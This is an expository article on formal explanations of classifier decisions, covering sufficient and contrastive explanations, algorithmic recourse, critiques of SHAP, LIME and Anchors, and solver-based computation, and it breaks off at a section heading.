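# Formal and actionable explanations of classifier decisions

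## What makes an explanation guaranteed, and what makes it actionable

A classifier is a function that takes a list of values, called features (such as an applicant's income or age), and returns one of a fixed number of classes. A particular list together with its class is called an instance. Lenders use classifiers to approve or refuse loans, and hospitals use them to help with diagnosis. A modern classifier can contain millions of internal numbers, so nobody can tell why a person got a particular result just by reading them. The field of explainable AI tries to give the reason in a form people can use.

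Most methods in the field offer some kind of approximation. Two lines of research aim for more. Formal explainability, which grew out of logic and automated reasoning, provides a proof, for example that the listed features fix the outcome whatever the other features are. Algorithmic recourse, which grew out of worries about lending and data protection, identifies something the person could change to get a different outcome from the same model. They belong together because both require establishing what the classifier does over a whole set of inputs, not just the one it was given.

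A person affected by a decision can ask why it went one way and why it did not go the other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that exact answers to these two questions determine each other. A reader can check this by hand on a small example.

### A loan decision with three features

Suppose a bank's model looks at three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a steady job, has savings, and has a guarantor, meaning someone who promises to repay if the borrower cannot. Its rule is

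approve if (steady job AND savings) OR guarantor.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, work through the same function with unnamed variables. There are only eight possible applicants:

| Steady job | Savings | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
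| **yes** | **no** | **no** | **refuse** |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

The applicant in bold has a steady job but neither savings nor a guarantor, and the model refuses the loan.

The two rows with no savings and no guarantor differ only in the job, and both end in refusal, so those two facts together guarantee a refusal. Neither is enough alone, because an applicant without savings gets the loan if there is a guarantor, and an applicant without a guarantor gets it with a job and savings. So {no savings, no guarantor} is a sufficient explanation. It is also the only one, because any set that omits either fact allows an approval.

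The model would approve this applicant if they had savings and nothing else changed. Adding only a guarantor would also lead to approval. Taking away their job would not change the decision. The contrastive explanations, which show why the model did not approve the applicant, are therefore {savings} and {guarantor}.

### The definitions

Number the features 1 to m. Let X be the set of all possible inputs, κ the classifier, v the instance's values and c = κ(v) the class they received. A set of features A is a *sufficient set* when

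∀x ∈ X: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ A) → κ(x) = c.

A set of features A is sufficient if every input that agrees with the instance on all of them gets the same class, c. A *sufficient explanation* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if you remove any feature.

For the other question, a set of features B is enough to change the class when

∃x ∈ X: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ B) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

A *contrastive explanation* is a set of features B such that some input matches the instance on every feature outside B but gets a different class, and no proper subset of B has this property.

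The two definitions differ in their quantifiers. The first must hold for every input in a region, so one counterexample refutes it, while the second needs only one witness. A contrastive explanation therefore makes a new decision possible but doesn't guarantee it, because changing the features in B changes the outcome only if they take the right values.

These ideas have other names in the literature. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, defined PI-explanations for one family of probabilistic classifiers, which they first converted into decision diagrams, flowcharts that always give the same decisions as the original classifiers. "PI" stands for prime implicant, a term from Boolean logic for a condition that forces an outcome and contains nothing superfluous. Later that year Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based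 Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, extended the idea to any classifier that can be written as constraints for a solver, a program that decides whether an input meeting given logical conditions exists. They treated explanation as abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation, so a sufficient explanation is often called an abductive explanation, or AXp, and a contrastive explanation is called a CXp.

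*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) distinguishes a prime implicant, which is a property of the whole classifier, from a sufficient explanation, which must also be true of the instance. In the loan model, refusals have two prime implicants, {no guarantor, no savings} and {no guarantor, no steady job}. The second cannot explain the refusal of an applicant who has a steady job.

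### Minimal is not the same as smallest

The guarantee is worthless unless the explanation must also use few features. The set of all features is always sufficient, because it leaves nothing free to vary, so a bank could answer any applicant's complaint by listing everything on the application form.

A sufficient set can be minimal in two senses. It is *subset-minimal* if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and *smallest* if no other sufficient set has fewer features. For example, another applicant has a steady job, savings and a guarantor, and {guarantor} and {steady job, savings} are each sufficient for approval. Both sets are subset-minimal, since neither a steady job nor savings is sufficient alone, but only {guarantor} is smallest.

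A realistic model can have many more sufficient explanations for a single decision. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 different sufficient explanations. The two shortest listed nine votes each, more than half of the 16. Across all of the classifier's decisions, the lengths ranged from nine to thirteen votes. A guaranteed explanation can therefore be long, and if guaranteeing a decision takes at least nine features, no shorter explanation gives the same guarantee.

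A great practical advantage of subset-minimality is that checking it takes few tests. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fixing more values only shrinks the region the claim has to cover. Marques-Silva (2023) points out in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that one can therefore establish minimality by testing the removal of one feature at a time. A nine-feature explanation needs nine tests, whereas the definition seems to require checking all 511 proper subsets. Finding a smallest explanation has no such shortcut and is much harder in the worst case. It may also bring little benefit, since Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) report in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* that experiments had not shown significant reductions in length. Most work in the field uses subset-minimal explanations.

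The definition doesn't determine which of the 30 explanations to show. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls minimal size the obvious criterion. As an alternative, it gives each feature a score that reflects its influence across all the explanations.

### How each kind of explanation determines the other

A *hitting set* for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved that, for any instance, the sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

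In the loan case, the contrastive explanations are {savings} and {guarantor}. A set that hits both must contain both features, so the only minimal hitting set is {savings, guarantor}, which is the one sufficient explanation. Conversely, a set hits {savings, guarantor} if it contains either feature, so the minimal hitting sets are {savings} and {guarantor}.

This follows from the fact that a set of features B can change the decision exactly when the features outside B are not sufficient to fix it. Suppose a sufficient set A shared no feature with some contrastive explanation B. Then the features outside B would include A and so would be sufficient, which contradicts the fact that B can change the decision. So every sufficient set hits, or shares a feature with, every contrastive explanation. Conversely, suppose A hits every contrastive explanation but is not sufficient. Then the features outside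 A can change the decision, so they contain a contrastive explanation that A does not hit, which is a contradiction. The sets that hit every contrastive explanation are therefore exactly the sufficient sets, and the minimal ones are the sufficient explanations. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that hit every sufficient explanation.

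A case with more going on comes from Shih and colleagues, whose paper includes a model of university admissions with four features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and meeting the expected grade average. A student with all four gets in, and the decision has three sufficient explanations:

- experience and grades
- experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

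No single feature appears in all three explanations. Five of the six possible pairs contain at least one feature from each explanation. The exception is {first application, exam}, which contains none from the first. By the theorem, the student should therefore still be admitted after losing any one feature or this pair, but rejected after losing any of the other five pairs. The probabilities in the paper are consistent with this. The model admits anyone at 0.50 or above, and the student falls to 0.29 without experience and the exam but is still at 0.91 without the first application and the exam.

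The theorem is older than explainable AI. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, looked for a way to find the broken parts of a machine from a description of how it should work. One of his examples is a circuit of five logic gates that adds binary digits. With inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should produce a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, but the faulty circuit produces the reverse. If both exclusive-or gates worked, the sum would be right, so at least one of them is broken. If the first exclusive-or gate, the second and-gate and the or-gate all worked, the carry would be right, so at least one of those is broken. Reiter called such groups conflict sets and proved that the possible diagnoses are their minimal hitting sets. The three diagnoses here are the first exclusive-or gate alone, the second exclusive-or gate with the second and-gate, and the second exclusive-or gate with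 the or-gate.

Diagnosing circuits translates into explaining classifiers if "this part works" becomes "this feature keeps its value" and the faulty output becomes a different class. A conflict set then becomes a sufficient set, and a diagnosis becomes a contrastive explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues prove their theorem by making this translation and citing Reiter. With the theorem, they could use decades of existing algorithms for listing every diagnosis of a faulty system.

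Marques-Silva derives the corollary that a feature appears in some sufficient explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one, which is useful in disputes. The refused applicant's steady job appears in no explanation of either kind, but this is true only for that applicant. A steady job would turn refusal into approval for someone with savings but no job and no guarantor.

### What the proof covers

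Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give the example of a bank that declines Clive's loan, giving as its reasons that he is between 30 and 45 and earns between 50K and 70K. The same bank approves Bessie's loan for exactly the same reasons. Methods that do not reason about the model itself can produce the same explanation for opposite decisions. Sufficient explanations rule this out, because if those two facts had been sufficient for refusal, the model would have refused Bessie too.

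The guarantee holds over X, the chosen set of inputs in the definition. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that formal explanations usually assume every combination of values is possible, which is often false. Suppose guarantors only back people who have savings. Applicants with a guarantor but no savings then drop out of the table, and {no savings} becomes a sufficient explanation by itself. The contrastive explanation {guarantor} also disappears, since it pointed to an applicant who cannot exist. Leaving impossible inputs in X makes explanations longer than necessary and can produce contrastive explanations that suggest changes leading to impossible inputs.

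Leaving possible inputs out is worse. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes explanations computed from the model's logic from those computed from a sample of its behaviour. If nobody in a sample of past applicants happened to have a guarantor, {no savings} is again provably sufficient over that sample, but the next applicant with a guarantor and no savings is a counterexample. The calculation is the same as in the previous case, but here the missing applicants can turn up. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2022) makes the set of inputs, X, an explicit part of its definition because X bounds the scope of any claim of sufficiency. An explanation is therefore incomplete if it comes with a proof but doesn't specify X.

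Even with the right X, the proof shows only how the model behaves, not whether its decisions are accurate or fair. The bank's rule may refuse people who would have repaid in full, and {no savings, no guarantor} would still correctly explain those refusals. If a model refuses women without savings, {woman, no savings} can be a valid sufficient explanation. This does not justify the model's decisions, but it is useful evidence for a complaint against them. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider whether gender occurs in any explanation of a refusal to be one of the most important questions to be able to answer.

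The proof also leaves out causal links between features. The definitions treat each feature as if it could be changed independently, but in practice changing one can change others. Suppose the refused applicant resigns to cash in a workplace pension. Savings change from no to yes, as the contrastive explanation suggested, but steady job changes from yes to no, and the table shows another refusal. The explanation was still correct, because it applied only if every other feature stayed the same, but it contained no information about whether they would.

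### Why a contrastive explanation is not yet advice

The other line of research began with the person's need to act. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that an explanation should help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that it can do so without describing the model's internal workings. They proposed telling a loan applicant, for example, that the bank denied the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. Such a statement describes a *counterfactual point*, one alternative input, ideally close to the original, that receives a different class. They acknowledged that producing the statement takes no knowledge of causes, and that it describes what the decision-maker believes, which need not match reality, as when someone trusts a person for being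 a Capricorn.

Their example does fix one defect of the contrastive explanation. If savings is an amount of money rather than a yes-or-no feature, {savings} means that some amount would secure the loan, but the applicant has to guess which. The example gives a figure, £45,000, but covers only that one input, so an erratic model could still refuse at £46,000. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva developed their conjunctive counterfactual explanations to address this by guaranteeing the new class over a whole region.

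A second defect remains in both. If "aged 50 or over" replaces "guarantor" in the loan rule, every calculation above stays the same. The refused applicant, aged 32, now has {savings} and {age} as contrastive explanations, but cannot act on the second. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) focus on this problem in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. They define *recourse* as a person's ability to obtain the desired decision from a fixed model by changing features within their control. People cannot change some features at will, and can change others in only one direction, as when they earn a doctorate. Marital status can change in principle, but Ustun, Spangher and Liu hold that a lender should not treat it as something to act on.

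A model can be transparent and still offer no recourse. Ustun and colleagues describe a case in which the most accurate possible classifier approves only people who have all of a set of yes-or-no features. The rule is easy to understand, but the model will always refuse a person who lacks one of the features and cannot acquire it.

They also distinguish recourse from explanation because, they argue, the changes that would flip a decision do not reflect the principal reasons for it. The duality theorem qualifies this somewhat. As long as a person can set the relevant features to any value, a minimal set of features that flips the decision is a contrastive explanation, and each feature in it belongs to some sufficient explanation. The features the person could change to flip the decision are then at least among the reasons for it. But a list restricted to changeable features leaves out the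 reasons nobody can act on, so a 32-year-old who is told only about savings won't learn from it that age also affected the decision.

When several changes would work, the mathematics doesn't determine which is better, because that depends on the person's circumstances. Watson and colleagues imagine a loan applicant, Anne, who could get approved either by saving more or by getting a college degree. She has just started a new job and would reach the savings target within a year, while a degree would mean giving up the job and taking on years of debt, so saving is the sensible advice for her.

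The hardest case is when a method finds no change a person could make to get a different decision. Ustun and colleagues observe that an ordinary explanation method may find none even when one exists. Their own method searches all the changes open to the person, under stated limits, so finding none that works proves that the person has no recourse under the model.

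## What feature rankings such as SHAP and LIME do and do not guarantee

LIME, SHAP and Anchors, the most widely used explanation tools, run the classifier on many inputs and summarise the results, without a proof or an exhaustive search. They work on almost any classifier because they do not use its internal structure, but for the same reason they provide no information about untested inputs.

### How the tools work

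LIME makes altered copies of the instance and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of the features, and counts copies close to the original more heavily. The weights are the explanation. A large positive weight on savings means that, among the copies, having savings was associated with approval. The simple model is chosen to fit the sampled copies well, but LIME does not guarantee that it matches the classifier on other inputs.

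SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from 1950s game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the members. The rule needs a value function ν, which gives a number for every set of features S. SHAP's ν(S) is the model's average output over the inputs that agree with the instance on S. A feature's score is the average change in ν when that feature joins, over all the orders in which the m features could join:

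Sv(i) = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)].

The refused loan applicant has a steady job, no savings and no guarantor. If approval counts as 1, refusal counts as 0 and the eight possible applicants are equally likely, the average result is 5/8, because the model approves five of the eight. Fixing "no guarantor" lowers the average to 1/4, and then fixing "no savings" lowers it to 0, after which fixing the job makes no difference. If the job is instead fixed right after the guarantor, it raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. Averaging each feature's effect over all six orders gives scores of +1/12 for the job, −7/24 for savings and −5/12 for the guarantor. These add up to −5/8, the difference between this applicant's result and the average. Exact Shapley values always add up to this difference. Most real models have too many sets of features to go through,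 so the SHAP tool usually estimates the scores.

Anchors produces a rule, such as "no savings and no guarantor, so refuse". It samples inputs that satisfy a candidate rule, estimates the rule's precision (the share of those inputs that get the same class) and adds conditions until the estimate is high enough. Marques-Silva quotes the original definition, under which "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". Anchors only estimates precision from samples, so it does not guarantee the sufficient set that this definition implies.

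### Testing the output with a solver

A solver can check whether a set of feature values is sufficient for a prediction by searching for a counterexample, an input that has the same values but gets a different class. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) illustrates this with a toy model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model classes a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this by its having no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset also has none of these, but the model classes it as an amphibian. A sufficient explanation for the viper uses six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

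They then ran the test on five public datasets. The models were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, in this case 50 trees per class, each three levels deep. Two of the datasets concern credit (*lending* and *german*), two concern reoffending (*recidivism* and *compas*), and *adult* is about whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. LIME needs to know how many features to list, so they gave it the length of an exact explanation for the same instance. A year later Ignatiev, in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, published the results with SHAP added. The table gives the share of explanations for which the solver found a counterexample:

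| Dataset | Instances | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 70.7% | 80.5% |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 85.9% | 99.4% |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 63.0% | 99.7% |

Some of the sufficient explanations contained unnecessary features. On the *german* dataset, all the sufficient SHAP explanations did, so none of them was minimal.

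Anchors does worst on four of the five datasets, although it is the only one of the three methods designed to give sufficient conditions. One reason is that its rules are short. On *german*, which has 21 features, its rules averaged 2.2 features, while the subset-minimal explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues computed averaged 9.0. On *lending*, the averages were 1.3 and 1.4, and Anchors was nearly always right, because sampling finds the relevant features when a decision depends on only one or two.

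The 99.7% figure means that nearly every rule had at least one counterexample when the tests allowed every combination of values. A rule that fails for one unusual combination counts the same as a rule that fails half the time. Marques-Silva reports that later results were less negative on average when the solver used background knowledge about which combinations occur.

A better measure of the damage is how often the rules fail. Ignatiev reports an experiment on small neural networks, using rules whose precision Anchors had estimated at about 0.99. A program that approximately counts the inputs satisfying a formula put the average precision at 0.67 on *adult*, 0.75 on *recidivism* and 0.87 on *lending*. The program's theoretical error margin was wide, but such programs are usually much more accurate than their margins suggest. Counting only inputs near each instance raised the figures to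 0.81, 0.80 and 0.92. Even there, rules that should have failed about 1% of the time failed on average about 20% of the time on *adult* and *recidivism*.

### A feature that decides the outcome and scores zero

The test is somewhat unfair to LIME and SHAP, because neither tool's top features are claimed to be sufficient. A fairer test is whether the scores at least separate the features that matter to a decision from those that don't. Formal explainability makes this distinction exact by defining a feature as *relevant* to a decision if it occurs in some sufficient explanation of it, and *irrelevant* otherwise. By the duality theorem, an irrelevant feature occurs in no contrastive explanation either.

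Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, construct classifiers for which the scores get this backwards. The smallest has two yes-or-no features and three classes, numbered 0, 3 and 4:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **1** | **1** | **3** |

The instance is the row in bold. The class is 3 whenever feature 1 is 1, and it changes if feature 1 changes. The only sufficient explanation is {1}, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

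The Shapley values need four averages:

- With nothing fixed, ν(∅) = (0 + 4 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5.
- With feature 1 fixed at 1, ν({1}) = (3 + 3)/2 = 3.
- With feature 2 fixed at 1, ν({2}) = (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5.
- With both fixed, ν({1, 2}) = 3.

There are two orders in which the features can join, and each counts for half:

Sv(1) = ½(3 − 2.5) + ½(3 − 3.5) = 0.25 − 0.25 = 0

Sv(2) = ½(3.5 − 2.5) + ½(3 − 3) = 0.5 + 0 = 0.5

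Feature 1 determines the class but scores zero. Adding it first raises the classifier's average output, and adding it second lowers the average by the same amount, so its two contributions cancel. The other feature receives all of the attribution, even though it makes no difference to this decision.

The scores in this example depend on how the classes are numbered, because the calculation averages class labels as if they were quantities. If the class numbered 4 were numbered 1 instead, feature 1 would score 9/8. But the same problem occurs with yes-or-no classes, where there is no such freedom in the numbering. Marques-Silva gives a classifier with four yes-or-no features in which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one scores 0.083.

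*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) examines how often feature scores misrepresent relevance across all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67% of these functions, some irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score for at least one instance. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. The worst case, in which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not, occurs in 3.96% of the functions and in 5,728 of about a million instances, or roughly one in 180.

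Misranking is more common in models built for practical use. Huang and Marques-Silva found an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one in 151 of the 768 possible instances of a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis. For one patient, the sufficient explanations were {age, vomiting} and {age, zone}, where zone records whether the patient lives in a rural, peri-urban or urban area. Vomiting and zone each scored 0.045. Petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, were irrelevant to that diagnosis but had a score larger in magnitude, −0.143.

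### Is the score wrong, or does it answer another question?

Strumbelj and Kononenko, early proponents of Shapley values as feature scores, wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Huang and Marques-Silva quote this claim and argue that their own examples refute it on any ordinary reading of "influence". This is their answer to the objection that Shapley values were never meant to measure sufficiency, so a mismatch with relevance proves nothing.

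The reply is partly right, because non-zero scores for irrelevant features are defensible as long as nobody reads them as reasons for a particular decision. In the loan model, the steady job is irrelevant to the refusal, but it scores +1/12 because a steady job makes approval more likely on average across all applicants. Similarly, feature 2 in the small classifier influences the model, but not when feature 1 is 1.

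The zero for feature 1 is much harder to defend. Someone who used the ranking to try to change the class would alter feature 2, which has no effect, and ignore feature 1, the only feature that can change it. The score is still a correct average, but that does not help a refused applicant whose lender took its stated reasons from the top of such a list.

### Repairing the score

A different reply accepts the counterexamples but blames the value function. The Shapley formula works for any ν, and averaging the model's output was only one choice. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) keeps the formula and replaces the average with a test:

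ν(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient set, and 0 otherwise.

In the small classifier, ν is 1 for {1} and {1, 2} and 0 for the other two sets. Feature 1 then scores ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and feature 2 scores 0. In the loan model, savings and the guarantor each score ½ and the steady job scores 0.

With this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so every contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions cannot cancel out. If a feature belongs to a sufficient explanation, adding it last completes that explanation and contributes 1, so its score is positive. Conversely, if adding a feature makes an insufficient set sufficient, every sufficient explanation inside the enlarged set must contain that feature, so it is relevant. The numbering of the classes also no longer matters, because the value depends only on whether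 the class stays the same.

Computing each value of ν now requires a proof of sufficiency. The tool nuSHAP, described in the same paper, reduces this work by sampling orders of the features, so its scores are estimates. For complex models, it also checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs or the training data, so an input it did not check can still be a counterexample.

The paper compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.0 for an image classifier on handwritten digits, but 0.84 for a decision tree on the *iris* flower data. The paper's conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two rankings is therefore too strong for the smallest models. These figures show that the choice of value function matters a great deal in practice,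 but not which ranking is more useful to a person.

### Why no score of this type can reveal the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a broad family of methods, it is not safe to infer from a positive score that increasing the feature would raise the output, or from a score near zero that changing it would do nothing. People often make both inferences. For example, the paper cites a study of clinical trials that took eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero to have no effect on the trial's measured benefit.

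The theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the model's output for the instance minus the model's average output over a baseline of one or more reference inputs. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

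The feature must also be able to vary over an interval around the instance, with part of the baseline lying outside that interval. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with almost any behaviour outside it, as reasonably large neural networks can. Under these conditions, a user who sees only the scores can, in the worst case, do no better than guess at random whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases.

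A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose that a model's output depends only on income. The applicant earns £30,000 and gets an output of 0.4, while the baseline person earns £50,000 and gets 0.6. Under completeness and linearity, the score for income must be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, whatever the model outputs at other incomes. The score is therefore the same whether the output rises steadily between the two incomes, so that a small raise helps the applicant, or dips just above £30,000 before rising, so that the same raise hurts. Changing the output at £50,000 would also change the score, even if the outputs near £30,000 stayed the same.

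The guarantee fails only because the family of models is so rich. If the user knows that the model is linear, most attribution methods identify it correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient (the slope of the output at the instance) because the gradient isn't complete, and the gradient gives the right direction for very small changes. The theorem doesn't apply to the repaired scores either, because they add up to 1, but those scores contain no information about direction. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on inputs that answer that question.

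### Why advice that works must sometimes jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, set two requirements for an attribution method designed to help people change decisions. It should be *recourse sensitive*, meaning that whenever a person can reach a satisfactory result by a limited change, the scores point towards some such change. It should also be *robust*, meaning that the scores are a continuous function of the input, so a tiny difference between two people never causes a jump in their scores.

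For some continuous models, provably no method can do both. The theorem assumes that people can move only a limited distance, that their satisfaction depends only on the model's output before and after the change, and that some change of output would satisfy a person who is not already satisfied. It also requires a line of possible inputs, longer than the permitted distance, along which people can move freely.

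One of their examples is an automatic check that accepts a passport-style photo only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let d be the person's brightness minus the background's. Suppose the check requires d to be at least 1 or at most −1, and the user can change d by at most 1. At d = −0.5 only lowering d works, so the score must be negative, and at d = 0.5 only raising it works, so the score must be positive. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no direction even though every user in this range has a change that works.

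The result also covers counterfactual points, since the difference between the suggested input and the original is a list of scores. Robustness seems the easier of the two properties to give up here. Two users with almost identical photos may get opposite advice, which looks arbitrary, but both pieces of advice work. A method with continuous scores must give some users no direction, or a wrong one, when a good one exists. Fokkema and colleagues also consider letting a method return several suggestions, so that a user near the middle could learn that both a darker and a lighter picture would pass.

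## Computing a sufficient explanation and what it costs for each kind of model

The loan model has only eight possible applicants, so anyone can check a sufficient explanation against the table. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible inputs, and one that uses exact incomes has far more. Formal methods therefore rewrite the model as constraints for a solver, which can rule out large groups of inputs at once instead of running the model on each one.

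### Translating the model into constraints

The language of the constraints depends on the model. A SAT solver works with yes-or-no variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", which is enough for the loan rule:

approve ↔ (job ∧ savings) ∨ guarantor.

Models that add up numbers usually need more than a plain SAT solver. SMT solvers combine logic with arithmetic, and mixed-integer solvers handle linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A MaxSAT solver satisfies every compulsory constraint and maximizes the total weight of the optional constraints it satisfies.

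A decision tree is a flowchart of tests on one feature at a time. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf, where the flowchart ends, becomes an if-then constraint. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, give the example of a small tree with output o:

- age ≥ 30 and income ≥ 50K → o = −1
- age ≥ 30 and income < 50K → o = 1
- 25 ≤ age < 30 → o = 3
- age < 25 → o = −2

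In a boosted-tree model, the class depends on whether the trees' outputs plus a constant add up to at least zero, so the translation needs one extra line for the sum. In a random forest, the trees vote instead. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) encoded forests for a plain SAT solver, whereas earlier encodings of boosted trees and neural networks needed SMT or mixed-integer solvers.

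A neural network consists of units that multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add a constant. A ReLU unit then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show the encoding on a network with two yes-or-no inputs and one ReLU unit, which computes x₁ OR x₂. The unit's output is t = max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0), and the class o is 1 if t is above 0. The maximum is the awkward part, because it isn't a linear equation. Two extra variables, s and z, take care of it:

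- x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 = t − s
- t ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if z = 1 then t ≤ 0
- if z = 0 then s ≤ 0
- o = 1 exactly when t > 0

The equation splits the sum into a positive part t and a negative part s. If both inputs are 0, the sum is −0.5, so t should be 0 and s should be 0.5. Without z, the solver could set t = 1 and s = 1.5, which satisfy the equation but give the wrong class. The yes-or-no variable z prevents this by forcing t or s to be zero. Every ReLU unit needs its own such variable, and in the worst case each one doubles the number of combinations, so large networks need specialised solvers called verifiers.

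### Asking for a counterexample

To test whether a set of features S is sufficient, one gives the solver the model's constraints and two additions: the features in S keep the instance's values, and the class is different. In symbols, the solver looks for an x that satisfies

(xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

S is sufficient exactly when no such counterexample exists.

In the OR network, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives class 1. To test whether x₂ = 0 is sufficient for that class, we fix it and have the solver search for an input that gives class 0. It finds x₁ = 0, with t = 0 and s = 0.5, so {x₂} is not sufficient. If we fix only x₁ = 1 instead, class 0 requires t = 0, which turns the equation into s = −0.5 − x₂. But s cannot be negative, so there is no counterexample and {x₁} is sufficient. This argument holds for both values of x₂, so we don't need to test them separately.

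### Dropping features one at a time

The standard method for finding a sufficient explanation is the *deletion algorithm*:

1. Start with all the features, which are always sufficient together.
2. Take one feature out and have the solver look for a counterexample to the rest.
3. If there is none, leave the feature out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Continue until every feature has had one test.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the algorithm to work from the early 1990s on linear programs that have no solution, and mention that some authors find it in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843).

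For the refused loan applicant, who has a steady job but no savings and no guarantor, the algorithm makes three solver calls:

| Feature taken out | Values that stay | Approved applicant with those values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady job | no savings, no guarantor | none exists | leave out |
| savings | no guarantor | steady job, savings, no guarantor | put back |
| guarantor | no savings | steady job, no savings, guarantor | put back |

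The result is {no savings, no guarantor}, the sufficient explanation that the full table gave.

The algorithm needs to test each feature only once because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that removing features from an insufficient set never makes it sufficient. When the algorithm puts a feature back, the other features still in the set are insufficient without it. Later steps can only remove more of those features, so the ones that remain are also insufficient without it. This holds for every feature in the final set, so the set is subset-minimal.

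The order in which features are tested can change the explanation. For the applicant with a steady job, savings and a guarantor, testing the job and savings first removes both and leaves {guarantor}. Testing the guarantor first removes it and leaves {steady job, savings}. Features tested early are more likely to be removed, so a lender that wants certain features in its explanations should test them last.

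Background knowledge about which applicants can exist is also easy to include. In the earlier case, where guarantors back only people with savings, one adds the constraint "guarantor → savings". The solver then finds no counterexample when the guarantor condition is removed, so the algorithm returns {no savings}.

For a contrastive explanation, the algorithm starts with every feature free to change. It fixes one feature at a time at the applicant's value and keeps it fixed if an approval is still possible. In the order job, savings, guarantor, this leaves {guarantor} free as the explanation. If the guarantor comes before savings, the explanation is {savings}.

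The same loop works with any monotone test. Chagas and colleagues use it to guarantee a minimum confidence as well as the class. In their example, two boosted trees classify a flower as *Iris setosa*, and its petal width alone is sufficient. Among all flowers with that petal width, the model's total score is either −5 or −3, depending on petal length. Both scores give setosa, and the weaker one, −3, corresponds to a confidence of 95.26%, which is the minimum that the explanation guarantees.

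For each candidate set, their method has the solver find the weakest score instead of a counterexample, and drops a feature only if that score stays beyond a threshold the user chooses. The required confidence cannot exceed the model's confidence in the instance itself. In their experiments on boosted trees, ordinary sufficient explanations often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the instance. Adding the confidence requirement lengthened the explanations only modestly.

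### Fewer solver calls with QuickXplain

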